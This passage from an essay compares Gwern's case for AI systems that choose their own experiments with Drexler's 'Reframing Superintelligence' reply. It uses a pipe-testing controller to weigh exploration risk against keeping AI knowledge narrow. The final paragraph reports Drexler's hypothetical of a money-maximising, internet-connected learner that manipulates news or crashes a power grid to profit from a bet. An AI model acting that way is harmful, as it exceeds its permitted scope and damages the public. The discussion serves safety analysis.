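Choosing its own tests saves the controller a great deal of data, as Gwern's argument predicts, but the methods of choosing that need fewer tests burst more pipes. If a burst pipe destroyed the plant, a controller that halved the range would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten tests. In an accurate simulation, halving would be the best method. Many of Gwern's examples, such as board games and image labelling, resemble the simulation, because a badly chosen experiment does no lasting harm. Although they show that keeping a learner's knowledge narrow is a serious handicap, they don't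 show that it should be free to experiment where mistakes are permanent.

A learner that can't choose its data may also learn a great deal if the data are broad enough. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early large language model that learned only by predicting text, was good at imitating agents. To keep such a system's knowledge narrow, its developers would also have to restrict the text.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, probably has the best reply to Gwern. He separates the system that learns from the agents it produces. A training system can run many copies of an agent in different environments and pool the results. It can also have one copy take actions that lower that copy's reward but improve what all of them learn. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same controller, and each tests a new valve once every three years. The developers get nearly one test a day, and an accident at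 one plant doesn't stop the learning. Separating the learner from the agents wouldn't help with an accident that affected all the plants at once.

Drexler also expects broad abilities to come from combining narrow components. A driving system might rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a component trained on playground scenes would have learned that children do this. The car could then avoid one of the gaps that worry Gwern without risky exploration. Somebody still has to collect the playground data, and there may be no such data on a danger that nobody has encountered.

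Drexler argues that, for tasks of limited scope and duration, developers can use optimisation to suppress "off-task modeling and planning" as well as wasteful actions. This is close to a direct argument for narrow knowledge, but it concerns engineering incentives rather than asymptotic optimality, and Drexler does not prove that the knowledge would disappear. Drexler also does not think that narrow knowledge is necessary for safety. In Drexler's view, a system can stick to a bounded task even if it knows a lot about the world, and such knowledge could improve its work on a task like translation.

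Separating the learner from the agent can keep an individual controller narrow, but the training system still has to learn what the valve does if anyone is to benefit from it. Someone also has to keep the two apart, and Drexler warns that developers can collapse the distinction. He gives the example of a reinforcement learning system that can read and write to the internet and whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might increase the value of a bet against a company's shares by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.
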